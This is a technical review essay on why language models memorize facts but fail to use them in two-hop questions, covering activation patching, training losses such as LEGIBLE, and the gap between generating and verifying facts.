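In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) turned each fact they took from a biomedical and an academic database into a question and answer. For example, they trained a model on the facts that the embryo expresses the protein IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. They then asked it which drug targets the proteins that the embryo expresses. Before training, their six models could answer 4–6% of the questions about single facts.

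They call the resulting failure the knowing–using gap and measure it in two ways:

$$\Delta A = A_{\text{recall}} - A_{\text{use}}, \qquad \Delta T = T_{\text{use}} - T_{\text{recall}}.$$

The accuracy gap $\Delta A$ is the difference between recall of the single facts and accuracy on two-hop questions at the end of training. The time lag $\Delta T$ is the number of extra passes through the data the model needs before it can reliably answer the two-hop question.

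To measure the lag, the researchers trained a separate copy of the model for each question, on only the facts it needed. Qwen2.5-3B learned the facts after 10.9 passes on average. After 30 passes, only 32% of the copies answered their two-hop question correctly. The copies that learned to answer it reliably took 16.9 passes on average, a lag of six passes. These runs trained only a small set of added weights. Training all the weights raised the 32% to 61% for this model but made almost no difference for two LLaMA models.

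The gap was much larger when one model learned 1,000 facts together. Qwen2.5-7B recalled 99.6% of the biomedical facts but answered only 12.4% of the two-hop questions correctly. It got 77.4% right on questions such as which protein carries both of two drugs. The answer to such a question is also the answer to a training question about each drug, so the model can answer correctly without using one fact to look up another.

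### Copying a hidden state between layers

Dai and colleagues used a method they call self-patching to find out whether the model had the information it needed. They ran the two-hop question, saved the hidden state of "embryo" at one layer, and inserted it at a different layer while the model reran the same question, trying every pair of layers. Biran's back-patching is similar, but it only moves states from later layers to earlier ones. Dai and colleagues also repeated self-patching throughout training.

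No patch helped before a model had memorized the facts. Of the runs that eventually learned to answer the two-hop question, 73% with LLaMA-3.1-8B and 63% with Qwen2.5-7B had at least one patch that produced the right answer at the moment of memorization. Without a patch, the models answered correctly in 12% and 5% of those runs. Patching then worked for more and more pairs of layers, until the model no longer needed it. In the runs that failed, the number of working pairs stopped growing before the model reached that point.

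Dai and colleagues attribute the stall to a shrinking training signal. If the model gives the right answer to a training question probability $p$, the update to that answer's score is proportional to $1-p$, so it is 500 times smaller when $p$ is 0.999 than when $p$ is 0.5. Once the model recalls a fact almost perfectly, further training on it barely changes the weights, and the training data has no two-hop questions. By contrast, the small transformers that learned to combine facts long after memorizing them were trained on many two-hop questions.

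The table shows how many two-hop questions a patch could correct after training on 1,000 facts.

| Model | Biomedical, no patch | Biomedical, best patch | Academic, no patch | Academic, best patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.8% | 44.0% | 4.6% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.4% | 50.4% | 6.8% | 31.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.2% | 31.6% | 8.2% | 18.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 18.2% | 45.8% | 7.2% | 22.2% |

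Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the patched scores are upper bounds, because choosing the best pair of layers requires knowing the answer, as it does in back-patching. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, which allow 756 patches per question.

One control inserted the hidden state of an entity from an unrelated question, which gave Qwen2.5-7B a score of 19.4%, far below 50.4%. But this control kept each state at its original layer, which allowed only 28 attempts per question, so it underestimates how much a long search can gain by luck.

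Other controls are more convincing. In about 500 runs where Qwen2.5-7B had memorized the facts but never learned to use them, patching the entity's name corrected 64.1% of the answers, compared with 40.3% for the last token and 13.6% for a random token. States from the single-fact training question worked at nearly the same pairs of layers as states from the two-hop question, so the wording of the two-hop question can't explain the effect. Asking Qwen2.5-7B to write out its reasoning raised its score to 39.0%. That score may be too low, because the researchers marked every reply without the label "Answer:" as wrong.

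The best patches moved states from either early or late layers into the middle ones. The patches from late layers fit the idea that the model finds the bridge too late, but those from early layers do not. Dai and colleagues conclude that the model stores facts in both early and late layers, but not where the middle layers can use them. However, an early state of "embryo" might contain little more than the word itself, and the middle layers might then look up the protein. A successful patch shows that the rest of the network can reach the answer from that state, but the state need not already contain the fact.

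Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, avoid this problem by swapping weights instead of hidden states. They fine-tuned four models on facts about which actors appeared together in invented films. They ran each original model but switched to its fine-tuned weights at selected tokens. Using the new weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token restored nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance. Using them everywhere else restored almost none.

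For some models and sentences, using the fine-tuned weights at the last token was enough for the model to name the co-star, even though the original weights had processed the actor's name. In these cases the final layers retrieved the co-star just before the model had to answer. A fact the model can retrieve only this way would come too late for the first step of a two-hop question.

### A word to say or an entity to read

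Shi makes a similar distinction. In the Lena Hart example, fine-tuning trains the model to say "Japan" when asked for her citizenship. To name her country's head of state, the model needs Japan as an entity about which it can look up another fact. The relevant hidden state is at the end of the description "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart".

Shi first tested which layers read this state in unedited models by taking the hidden state of an entity's name from a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Japan", and inserting it at the end of a description of that entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, inserting it into layers 2–10 raised accuracy from 6% to as much as 20%. Accuracy was 34% when the question named the entity. Inserting the state into later layers helped less, and blocking attention to the description from layer 24 onwards had almost no effect. The second step therefore seems to start reading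 the bridge in the middle layers and to finish by layer 24 of 28.

After fine-tuning, the hidden state in those layers had barely moved towards the new entity. At layer 24, it was closer to the new entity than to the old one for 38% of questions, up from 23% before the edit. Many wrong answers were the bridge entity itself, such as "Japan" when the question asked for a head of state.

Replacing that one state fixed many of the failures. In Qwen2.5 models edited by fine-tuning and similar methods, accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions rose from 21–28% to 54–55%. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. Putting the old entity back into models trained with Shi's method reduced their accuracy from 51–53% to 12–31%, which shows that many of their correct answers depended on the state of the bridge.

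The same replacement also worked in an unedited Qwen2.5 model, which gave the answer that followed from the inserted entity for 68% of questions. This is strong evidence that a pretrained model can use the bridge at that position to look up the second fact. The same kind of test could show whether a model uses Lennon to find Yoko Ono when asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine".

The weakness of Shi's patch is that it supplies the correct bridge entity from outside. Self-patching avoids this by using only states from the model's own run, but it searches hundreds of layer pairs for one that works.

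### Training a fact into the middle layers

Both studies turn their diagnosis into an extra term in the training loss. The method of Dai and colleagues, layer-wise self-distillation, trains the middle layers to match later ones:

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\frac{\lVert h_{\text{middle}} - h_{\text{late}}\rVert^2}{\lVert h_{\text{late}}\rVert^2}.$$

Here $h_{\text{middle}}$ is the hidden state of the entity's name halfway up the network, and $h_{\text{late}}$ is its state three-quarters of the way up. The late state serves as a fixed target. With $\lambda = 1$, accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 9.6% to 18.7% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 13.2% to 15.7% in LLaMA-3.2-3B, with little loss of recall. Two-hop accuracy kept rising after the models had memorized the facts, which supports the explanation for the stall. But the best patches had reached 54.2% in Qwen2.5-3B, so most of the possible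 gain was not achieved.

The method may not work by moving facts from late layers to earlier ones. In pilot runs on Qwen2.5-3B, training layer 18 to match the earlier layer 11 gave 15.9%, about the same as training layer 11 to match layer 18 (15.3%), so making the layers more alike may help whichever layer is trained to match the other.

Shi calls the approach behind LEGIBLE read-equivalent writing. Its loss pulls the hidden state for the bridge's description towards the one for its name:

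$$L = L_{\text{text}} + w\left(\frac{\lVert h_t(d) - e_t\rVert^2}{\lVert e_t\rVert^2} + L_{\text{keep}}\right).$$

$L_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary training loss on the new fact. $h_t(d)$ is the state at layer $t$ for the description "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and $e_t$ is the original model's state for "Japan" in "This is about Japan". $L_{\text{keep}}$ penalizes changes to the states for the same kind of description of three other people. In Qwen2.5-7B, $t$ is 24, the layer by which the second step has finished reading.

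Shi tested both methods on the 213 questions that use a new fact as a bridge to an old one.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original facts) | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Layer-wise self-distillation | 23% | 11% | 25% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

If answers that also name the bridge or the old answer count as wrong, LEGIBLE scores 45–53%, still higher than the models' original facts (30–37%) and plain fine-tuning (11–21%).

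The form of the target matters as well as its location. When Shi kept everything else the same but trained the state to match the vector that makes the model output "Japan", accuracy was only 22–23%. Matching the vector for "Japan" at the bottom of the network gave 25–27%. Balesni and colleagues had used similar targets when they rewarded Llama for representing a spouse internally, which may be one reason their extra training did not help.

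Results from the looped model of Zhang and colleagues also support the idea that the form of the hidden state matters. After the first layer of the model's second pass, the hidden state of a bridge entity had a cosine similarity of 0.81 to the state the model formed when it read that entity's name directly. In the ordinary model, the corresponding similarity was about zero. The looped model could use many facts as a second step that the ordinary model could not use that way.

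Models used facts taught with LEGIBLE more accurately than facts they had learned in pretraining, perhaps because pretraining also stores some facts mainly as words to output. To test this, Shi retrained Qwen2.5 on first-step facts it already knew. On questions with new second steps, LEGIBLE raised accuracy from 75% to 89%, while plain fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%.

### Why the two studies disagree about a remedy

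Layer-wise self-distillation helped every model in one study but did worse than plain fine-tuning in the other. The two studies tested it on different tasks. Dai and colleagues trained models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on 1,000 new facts at once, and both facts in each chain were new. Shi edited 7- and 8-billion-parameter models one case at a time. Each edit had to replace an old answer, and the models had learned the second fact in each chain during pretraining.

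That last difference may explain much of the disagreement, because the method severely damaged the models' other knowledge in Shi's tests. After the edit, Llama 3 8B correctly answered only 7% of questions about unrelated facts it had known before, compared with 65% after plain fine-tuning. A model that has lost most of its old facts is unlikely to retrieve the second fact in a chain. In the other study, this damage would not have lowered the score directly, since the training data contained every fact the questions needed.

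Training with $\lambda = 1$ may have caused this by making the middle and late states of a name almost identical. The layers between them then barely change the name's state, although other facts may depend on the processing in those layers. Dai and colleagues also got gains with $\lambda = 0.1$, though smaller ones. That setting might do less harm, but Shi used $\lambda = 1$ throughout.

LEGIBLE has not been tested on the harder task of learning 1,000 new facts at once. It scored 85–89% when both facts in a chain were edits, but each model had learned only the edits for one case, so the answer was one of very few names it had just been trained to say. Shi also scored more leniently, accepting the right name anywhere in a ten-token answer to either of two wordings of the question, while Dai and colleagues required the whole output to match.

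### How pretraining makes new facts usable

Models can sometimes use a fine-tuned fact as a step towards another answer. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, investigated which parts of a network make this possible. Suppose a model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo and can then say that people in his city speak Japanese. In their account, fine-tuning stores the link from Doe to Tokyo in "informative" components. Upstream components supply these with a representation of Doe, and downstream components get from Tokyo to Japanese. The three groups together are called extractive structures. The upstream and downstream components must already be able to perform their steps before fine-tuning.

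To find where the model stores new facts, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers, while keeping some layers fixed. One set of questions used the new fact as the first step, as in the Tokyo example, and the other used it as the second step. For instance, the model learned that Doe is the mayor of London and had to name the mayor of the city that contains Tower Bridge. The score is the average rank of the right answer among all the possible answers, where 0 is perfect. The untrained model scored above 9.

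| Layers that could change | New fact as first step | New fact as second step |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| Last 8 | 6.5 | 0.5 |

The model recalled the new facts perfectly in all three cases, but how it could use them depended largely on where it stored them.

Balesni and colleagues had not tested a real first fact with an invented second one. Here that combination often worked, although ranking the right answer highly is easier than producing it. They had also stored birthplaces in layers 12–24 of Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers like OLMo, without much benefit. Those birthplaces may have been too low in the network, since facts in OLMo's first 24 layers worked poorly as second steps.

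The results also complicate Shi's claim that fine-tuning writes facts near the output. When Feng and colleagues reset OLMo's first 24 layers after ordinary fine-tuning, the average rank of facts such as Doe's city worsened from 0 to 5.1. Resetting the last eight layers had no effect. This suggests that fine-tuning had stored much of the information in the earlier layers, where the model could use it as a first step. Fine-tuning did not have to replace an earlier city for Doe, though. At about three times the learning rate, OLMo still learned the facts but was much worse at using them.

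Feng and colleagues propose that models build extractive structures when they train on a consequence of a fact already stored in their weights, because retrieving the fact helps predict the consequence. If the consequence comes before the fact in training, the model can only memorize the consequence.

To test this, they invented two relations, "dax" and "wug", and assigned an animal to each city. If the tiger stands for Tokyo, then "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained copies of OLMo on both kinds of statement about 80 people, then on only "dax" facts about 20 others. Copies trained on the "dax" facts first, or on a mix of these and their "wug" consequences, could usually infer the new people's animals. Copies trained on the consequences first did much worse, although they had learned the same statements.

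The researchers also isolated the weight changes from the second stage, in which a model that knew the facts learned their consequences. They added these changes to a model that had learned different cities for the same people:

$$W_{\text{graft}} = W_{\text{new facts}} + \left(W_{\text{facts, then consequences}} - W_{\text{facts}}\right).$$

The average rank of the animals that followed from the new cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13. Adding the changes from training on the consequences alone improved it only to 8.38. The second stage had therefore taught the model to get from cities to animals in a way that also worked for facts it had not seen. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 7B showed the same effects, but more weakly and only with suitable training settings.

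## Recognizing a fact that the model cannot generate

A model may recognize a fact that it cannot state. For example, it might answer "yes" when asked whether Maren Tolvik designed the Skarnholm Lighthouse, but give another name when asked who designed it. Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap. Verification here means judging a proposed answer, although some tests have the model choose from a list instead.

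Generation is harder partly because there are many possible answers. The model has to choose each token of the name from a vocabulary of 100,000 or more, and one wrong token makes the answer wrong. If the name has four tokens and the model gives each correct one a probability of 70%, it writes the whole name only 24% of the time. To verify the name, it only has to choose between "yes" and "no". The verification question also supplies the name, so the model can start from Tolvik and recall what she designed, as it can in multiple-choice versions of reverse questions.

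Some answers are easier to check than to produce for reasons other than memory. Anyone can check a proposed factorization by multiplying, but nothing in the name "Maren Tolvik" shows that she designed the lighthouse. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) therefore separates factual gaps from computational ones. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that as models improved, their accuracy at validating answers to hard exam questions rose faster than their accuracy at answering them. A model can check many such answers by reasoning, so this result is weak evidence about memory.

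### Chance and elimination

A model can get half of all yes-or-no questions right by guessing, but it will almost never guess a name correctly. Multiple-choice questions also make guessing easier, since a model that can rule out two of four options will be right half the time by guessing between the other two. The choice of wrong options can therefore greatly change the result. In *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu et al., 2023), GPT-4 picked the correct summary of a document 100% of the time when the wrong summaries were off topic, but 19% of the time when they contained subtle errors.

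Davidson and colleagues propose a score that corrects for guessing. Let $a$ be the share of correct candidates that the model accepts, $b$ the share of wrong candidates that it rejects, and $\alpha$ the share of all candidates that are wrong. The score is

$$V' = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\, b - \max(\alpha,\, 1-\alpha).$$

The last term is the accuracy of a model that always gives the more common answer. Suppose half the candidates are wrong, and a model correctly labels 90% of the correct ones and 70% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.80$, which is 0.30 above the baseline of 0.50.

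Suppose the same model, whose verification accuracy of 0.80 is 0.30 above chance, generates the right answer 10% of the time. The 0.30 and the 10% are not on the same scale, because a perfect verifier would be only 0.50 above chance. A model that recognized 60% of the facts and guessed on the rest would also have an accuracy of 0.80, so 60% is the fairer figure to compare with 10%. Accuracy also depends on the mix of right and wrong candidates. If only one candidate in ten is wrong, the first model's accuracy is 0.88, slightly worse than the 0.90 it would get by always saying yes.

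### Invented facts through three stages of training

Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts about medicine, politics and other subjects, for example that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They fine-tuned two sizes of model, between 3 and 14 billion parameters, from each of four open families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2). The training text stated every fact in ten wordings and contained no questions. The test prompts told the models to reason before answering, so the results do not show what the models could recall or recognize without reasoning first.

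All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. For a while, a model could verify facts well above chance while generating almost none. More training usually closed this gap, and did so sooner in larger models, but the smaller Phi-4 model still had a gap when training ended. The training loss can fall steadily while the gap opens and closes, so a developer who watches only the loss will not notice the gap.

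Next, the researchers continued training the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. Their ability to generate the invented facts collapsed, while verification declined slowly and then levelled off. Some of this difference arises because guessing keeps verification near 50%, whereas generation can fall to zero. But guessing alone would leave every model at the same level, and verification stayed higher in larger models and in those that had trained on the facts for longer.

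In the third stage, the researchers rewrote all the sentences about a fact to give a new answer. The models began generating the new answer, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. The training data included no statement that the old answer was now wrong, and both answers could be true for some facts, since a disease can have two cures.

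One weakness of these experiments is that the wrong candidates were real names, as in the question of whether Hoibalbali cures malaria. The researchers avoided pairing an invented drug with an invented disease because they thought such a question would have no well-defined answer. But a model could then pass without knowing which drug goes with which disease, by accepting any claim that joins two names from the fine-tuning text and rejecting any that includes a real name. A harder test would be to train a model on several invented drugs and diseases and then ask it about mismatched pairs.

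### Share prices, game scores and lottery numbers

The same researchers tested models from the GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 families, which newer models have since overtaken, on facts from 2002 to 2024. The facts were closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery. The researchers could not see the training data, but the web covers share prices far more than old lottery draws, and recent years more than earlier ones. The models could neither generate nor verify the most obscure facts. They could verify but not generate facts with more coverage, and could do both for facts with the most coverage. They could never do both for lottery numbers.

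For NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 generated the right score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Suppose Alice remembers a score correctly and Bob does not, and they ask the model about each score separately. If the model's errors on the two questions are independent, it will accept only Alice's score 70% of the time, only Bob's 2%, both 10%, and neither 18%.

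If GPT-5.4 had recognized only the scores it could generate and guessed on the others, its verification accuracy would have been 75%. Its actual accuracy was 84%, so it recognized some scores that it could not generate. The result is different when averaged over all three kinds of fact. The last column of the table is calculated in the same way, as $G + (1-G)/2$, where $G$ is the share of facts that the model generated.

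| Model | Generated | Verified | Verified, if the model recognized only what it generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 50% |

For these averages, Davidson and colleagues subtract the first figure from the second without applying their correction for guessing, and report that smaller models have larger gaps. But guessing alone would produce that pattern, because a model that generates fewer facts has more left to guess. GPT-5.4 nano has the largest gap of the six even though it verified facts less accurately than a coin toss. The averages may still hide real gaps for some years, as with the 2013 games. The GPT-5.4 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro also declined to answer some generation questions,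 while no model declined to verify an answer, so they may have withheld some answers they could have generated.

Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium hardly changed generation. In GPT-5.4 mini, it mostly made the model more likely to accept a candidate, whether correct or wrong. The share of correct candidates that the model accepted rose from 71% to 91%, while the share of wrong ones that it rejected fell from 54% to 43%.

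The researchers looked for the two-answers state in these models using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly song chart. They asked whether a song held a certain position in one week when it had really held that position in a nearby week. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash rejected such claims less often than claims about a random song from the top ten, especially when the weeks were adjacent. In GPT-5.4 the effect was stronger for songs from earlier weeks, as one would expect if old answers survive an update. In Gemini 3 Flash, songs from later weeks interfered about as much as songs from earlier weeks. Another, simpler explanation is that a song at number four last week is probably still near number four, so the claim is closer to the truth than one about a random song.

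### When generation is the stronger ability

Early work on this subject tested whether models agree with themselves. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) had a model write one correct and one misleading answer to a trivia question, then asked it which was correct. They put the two answers in random order, because a model asked only whether its own answer is right can score perfectly by always saying yes. GPT-4 agreed with itself on 95% of the trivia questions and 76% on average across five kinds of task, where chance was about 50%. Agreement does not show whether a model is better at generating answers or at recognizing them, since it can make the same mistake in both.

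West and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, including dialogue, summaries and reading comprehension. On ten of them, at least one model wrote better responses than people did but was worse than people at picking the correct response from a list. These results are relative to human performance, and few of the tasks resemble recalling a single fact. A document has many acceptable summaries, for example, and a model needs to produce only one of them, but to choose between similar summaries it has to detect a small error.

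Models can also generate a simple fact but fail to recognize it. As described earlier, models that learned invented facts with the description before the name could name a composer but not pick him from a list, apparently because they start recall from names. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Gemma-2-2B. The model's most likely next word after "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", but it answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit. Web text probably contains many sentences like the first and few questions like the second.

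### Training generation to agree with verification

If a model judges answers better than it generates them, its judgements could be used to train it to generate better answers. Results on factual questions have been disappointing. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-30B on the cases where its generated answer and its judgement agreed. Agreement on trivia questions rose from 80% to 96%, but the share of generated answers that were correct rose only from 66.3% to 67.5%. Fine-tuning on all the cases raised that share to 68.4%.

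Rodriguez and colleagues tried to make a model's probability of generating an answer correlate with how confidently it judges the answer to be correct. Their main method adjusts the judgements to match generation, but they also tested the reverse. Training Gemma-2-2B's generation to match its judgements on trivia questions raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.30, but the mean reciprocal rank of the correct answers fell from 0.53 to 0.17, so the model became much worse at answering the questions. A likely reason is that the method compares answers to different questions, and every answer in this dataset was correct. In each comparison, it lowered the probability of the correct answer that the model was less sure about.

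FLORA, a later method, corrects this. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, compare only answers to the same question and allow for how common each answer is. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct names for the same event, but a model will generate the first far more often because people write it more often. The difference in probability doesn't mean that the model doubts the second. FLORA therefore scores an answer $y$ to a question $x$ as

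$$s(y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p'(y),$$

where $p'(y)$ is the probability of the same words with no question, or when the prompt asks for a wrong answer. Suppose "heart attack" has a probability of 0.6 after the question and 0.02 without it, and "myocardial infarction" has 0.03 and 0.001. The question makes each of them 30 times as likely, so they get the same score. Training then raises the score of the answer that the model judges more likely to be correct, relative to the other. It also uses some answers that the researchers labelled as right or wrong.

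In the task closest to factual recall, Gemma-2-9B had to name members of a category, such as birds. The first column of results shows the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Method | Correct answer scores higher | Correlation with the model's judgements |
|---|---|---|
| No training, raw probabilities | 66.9% | 0.32 |
| No training, corrected for frequency | 81.2% | 0.48 |
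| Ordinary fine-tuning on labelled answers | 88.1% | 0.64 |
| RankAlign | 91.6% | 0.75 |
| FLORA | 92.5% | 0.74 |

The correction removed much of the apparent gap without any training, and ordinary fine-tuning on labelled answers accounted for most of the rest. FLORA had a larger advantage in programming and in following detailed instructions. In instruction following, it raised Gemma-2-9B's correlation from 0.36 to 0.63, while the earlier methods lowered it. The models' judgements stayed as accurate or improved. But the researchers scored fixed sets of answers and did not show that a model's first answer to a question improves. They also did not test facts with a single answer, such as who designed a building.

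### A stored fact or a weak association

Recognition may require only a weak link between the question and the answer. Suppose a model asked who designed the Skarnholm Lighthouse gives Tolvik, the correct answer, a probability of 5%, a more famous architect 40%, and 55 other names 1% each. It will generate a wrong name 95% of the time. If it chose between two names in proportion to these probabilities, it would prefer Tolvik to one of the 55 other names 83% of the time, but to the famous architect only 11% of the time. The model would therefore seem to recognize the fact when tested with a random wrong name, but not when tested with the famous architect. A link that strengthens in training and later fades could also explain why models learn to verify facts before they can generate them, and lose the ability to verify them after they lose the ability to generate them.

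Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, point out that a model can judge single statements well because it represents its own uncertainty, even if it hasn't stored the right answer. They propose a stricter test that requires the right answer to rank above every plausible wrong one. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They ranked the answers by several measures, including the probability of generating them, the model's probability of calling them true, and the score from a linear probe trained on other questions.

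For every model and kind of fact, the model's judgements ranked answers better than its generation probabilities did, and the probe ranked them better still. In 9% of questions, the probe put the right answer first even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts and the researchers had added it to the list by hand. The weak link in the lighthouse example cannot explain those cases, because the model was more likely to generate the wrong answers. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo Buses" a probability of almost zero. When asked to judge, it rated "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" equally likely to be correct, and only the probe put "Volvo Buses" first.

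Luck may account for some of the 9%. A random ranking puts the right answer above $n$ wrong ones with probability $1/(n+1)$, so the result is stronger evidence for questions that drew many different wrong answers. As with any probe, the model may also not use the information that the probe detects. It would be stronger evidence of a stored fact if the model accepted the right answer, rejected each of the wrong answers it is most likely to generate, and could use the right answer when answering a question about something else. A model with only a weak association should fail when it assigns the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one.

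## Retrieving facts by writing related text first

A model that gets a question wrong when it answers immediately can often answer correctly after writing some related text. In 2021 and 2022, researchers had to prompt models to do this, but current models do it in their built-in thinking. Writing first helps even with questions about a single fact, which seem to require no reasoning. Experiments from 2026 suggest that the benefit comes partly from extra computation and partly from the related facts that a model recalls as it writes.

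### Reciting a passage before answering

In *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 write up to 20 statements about each question. A second model, T5, received them one at a time, and the answer to which it assigned the highest probability was kept. On its own, T5 completed "the word children means ___ or more kids" with "one", but it switched to "two" when given GPT-3's statement that "child" means one kid. The statements raised T5's accuracy from 64.1% to 72.5% on questions about everyday numbers and from 44.9% to 55.0% on school science. Random sentences from GPT-3 added only about a point on these tests, so the content of the statements mattered. But GPT-3 was much larger than T5 and may have stored facts that T5 had not, so the gains don't show that a model can improve its own recall.

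Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022), in *Generate rather than Retrieve*, used one model for both steps. They asked InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, to write a background document for each question and then answer from it. Accuracy rose from 20.9% to 28.0% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, but only from 57.5% to 59.0% on the trivia questions of TriviaQA.

*Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains the idea with the digits of pi. Few texts say that the tenth decimal is 5, but many print 3.1415926535. A student who writes out the digits first can read off the answer. The paper's method, called recitation, has three steps.

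1. The prompt gives a few example questions, each with a passage that contains the answer. The model then writes a passage for a new question.
2. The model reads its passage and answers the question.
3. It repeats this with 20 different passages, and the most common answer wins.

Sun and colleagues print four passages that the model UL2 wrote when asked when daylight saving time started in the United States. One is about Britain and gives the year 1916. Two explain what daylight saving time is but give no dates. The fourth correctly says that the United States started it in 1918. A model that wrote only the passage about Britain could easily answer 1916, which is why the method takes a vote.

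Recitation raised accuracy on Natural Questions by 3 to 4 points in all four models tested, including from 31.5% to 35.8% in OpenAI's Codex. On TriviaQA, UL2 rose from 48.7% to 53.4%. These comparisons favor recitation, because the direct method had only one attempt per question, with no vote among several answers. A fairer test used questions that need two facts and gave recitation and ordinary step-by-step reasoning 20 attempts each. Google's PaLM scored 20.5% when it answered directly, 23.7% with reasoning and 26.5% with recitation. In UL2 and OPT, recitation beat reasoning by only about one point.

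The errors often came from the passages. For 21% of the TriviaQA questions, none of the 20 passages UL2 wrote contained the right answer. For another 20%, at least one attempt gave the right answer, but the vote selected a different one.

### Why a passage can help

Yu and colleagues describe the two steps with a formula. If $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer and $d$ a document, then

$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_d p(a \mid d, q)\,p(d \mid q).$$

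A model that answers immediately does not compute this sum, just as it does not apply Bayes' rule to a reverse question. Writing one document and answering from it approximates the sum with a single term. Both steps may be easier than answering directly, because writing an encyclopedia-style passage is close to what the model did in pretraining, and the answer then comes up in the kind of text where the model learned it.

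The model still has to get from the question to a useful passage. Suppose it has read about the Skarnholm Lighthouse only in the sentence "Maren Tolvik designed the Skarnholm Lighthouse" and has to say who designed it. If it begins a passage with the lighthouse, it still has to produce Tolvik's name from the lighthouse's. But if it starts listing Norwegian architects and what each one built, it may write Tolvik's name and then complete the sentence it learned. Writing text first could therefore help with reverse questions without creating a link from the lighthouse to Tolvik.

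### The same model with thinking on and off

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with or without thinking. Each model has the same weights in both modes, so a difference in accuracy cannot come from a difference in stored facts. The researchers used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a corrected set of hard factual questions, about 90% of which need only one fact. The other 1,000 questions, from EntityQuestions, were about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels.

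Each model answered every question 100 times in each mode. The researchers measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers are correct, the standard estimate for one question is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With 5 correct answers out of 100, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is about 42%.

Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions, and it nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score on SimpleQA Verified at some values of $k$. The advantage often grew with $k$. If thinking only made fairly likely answers more likely, the model without thinking should catch up as it gets more attempts. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that thinking makes some answers available that the model would otherwise almost never give.

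Writing related text first does not seem to help mainly by breaking a question into steps. Questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, although there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

### Filler text

A model that thinks before it answers performs more computation, whatever it writes. To measure the effect of the extra computation alone, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original, and then had the model answer. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with this filler on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

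With thinking mode on, the model did worse when the sentence appeared only once than with the full-length filler, so the extra length itself helped. The improvement therefore didn't come only from developers training the model mostly in thinking mode.

In one case, the model had to say when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 when it did not think first and 2018, the correct year, when it did. In its thinking, the model only restated the question and planned a web search it could not perform. Repeated filler text also led to 2018, but a single "Let me think" did not.

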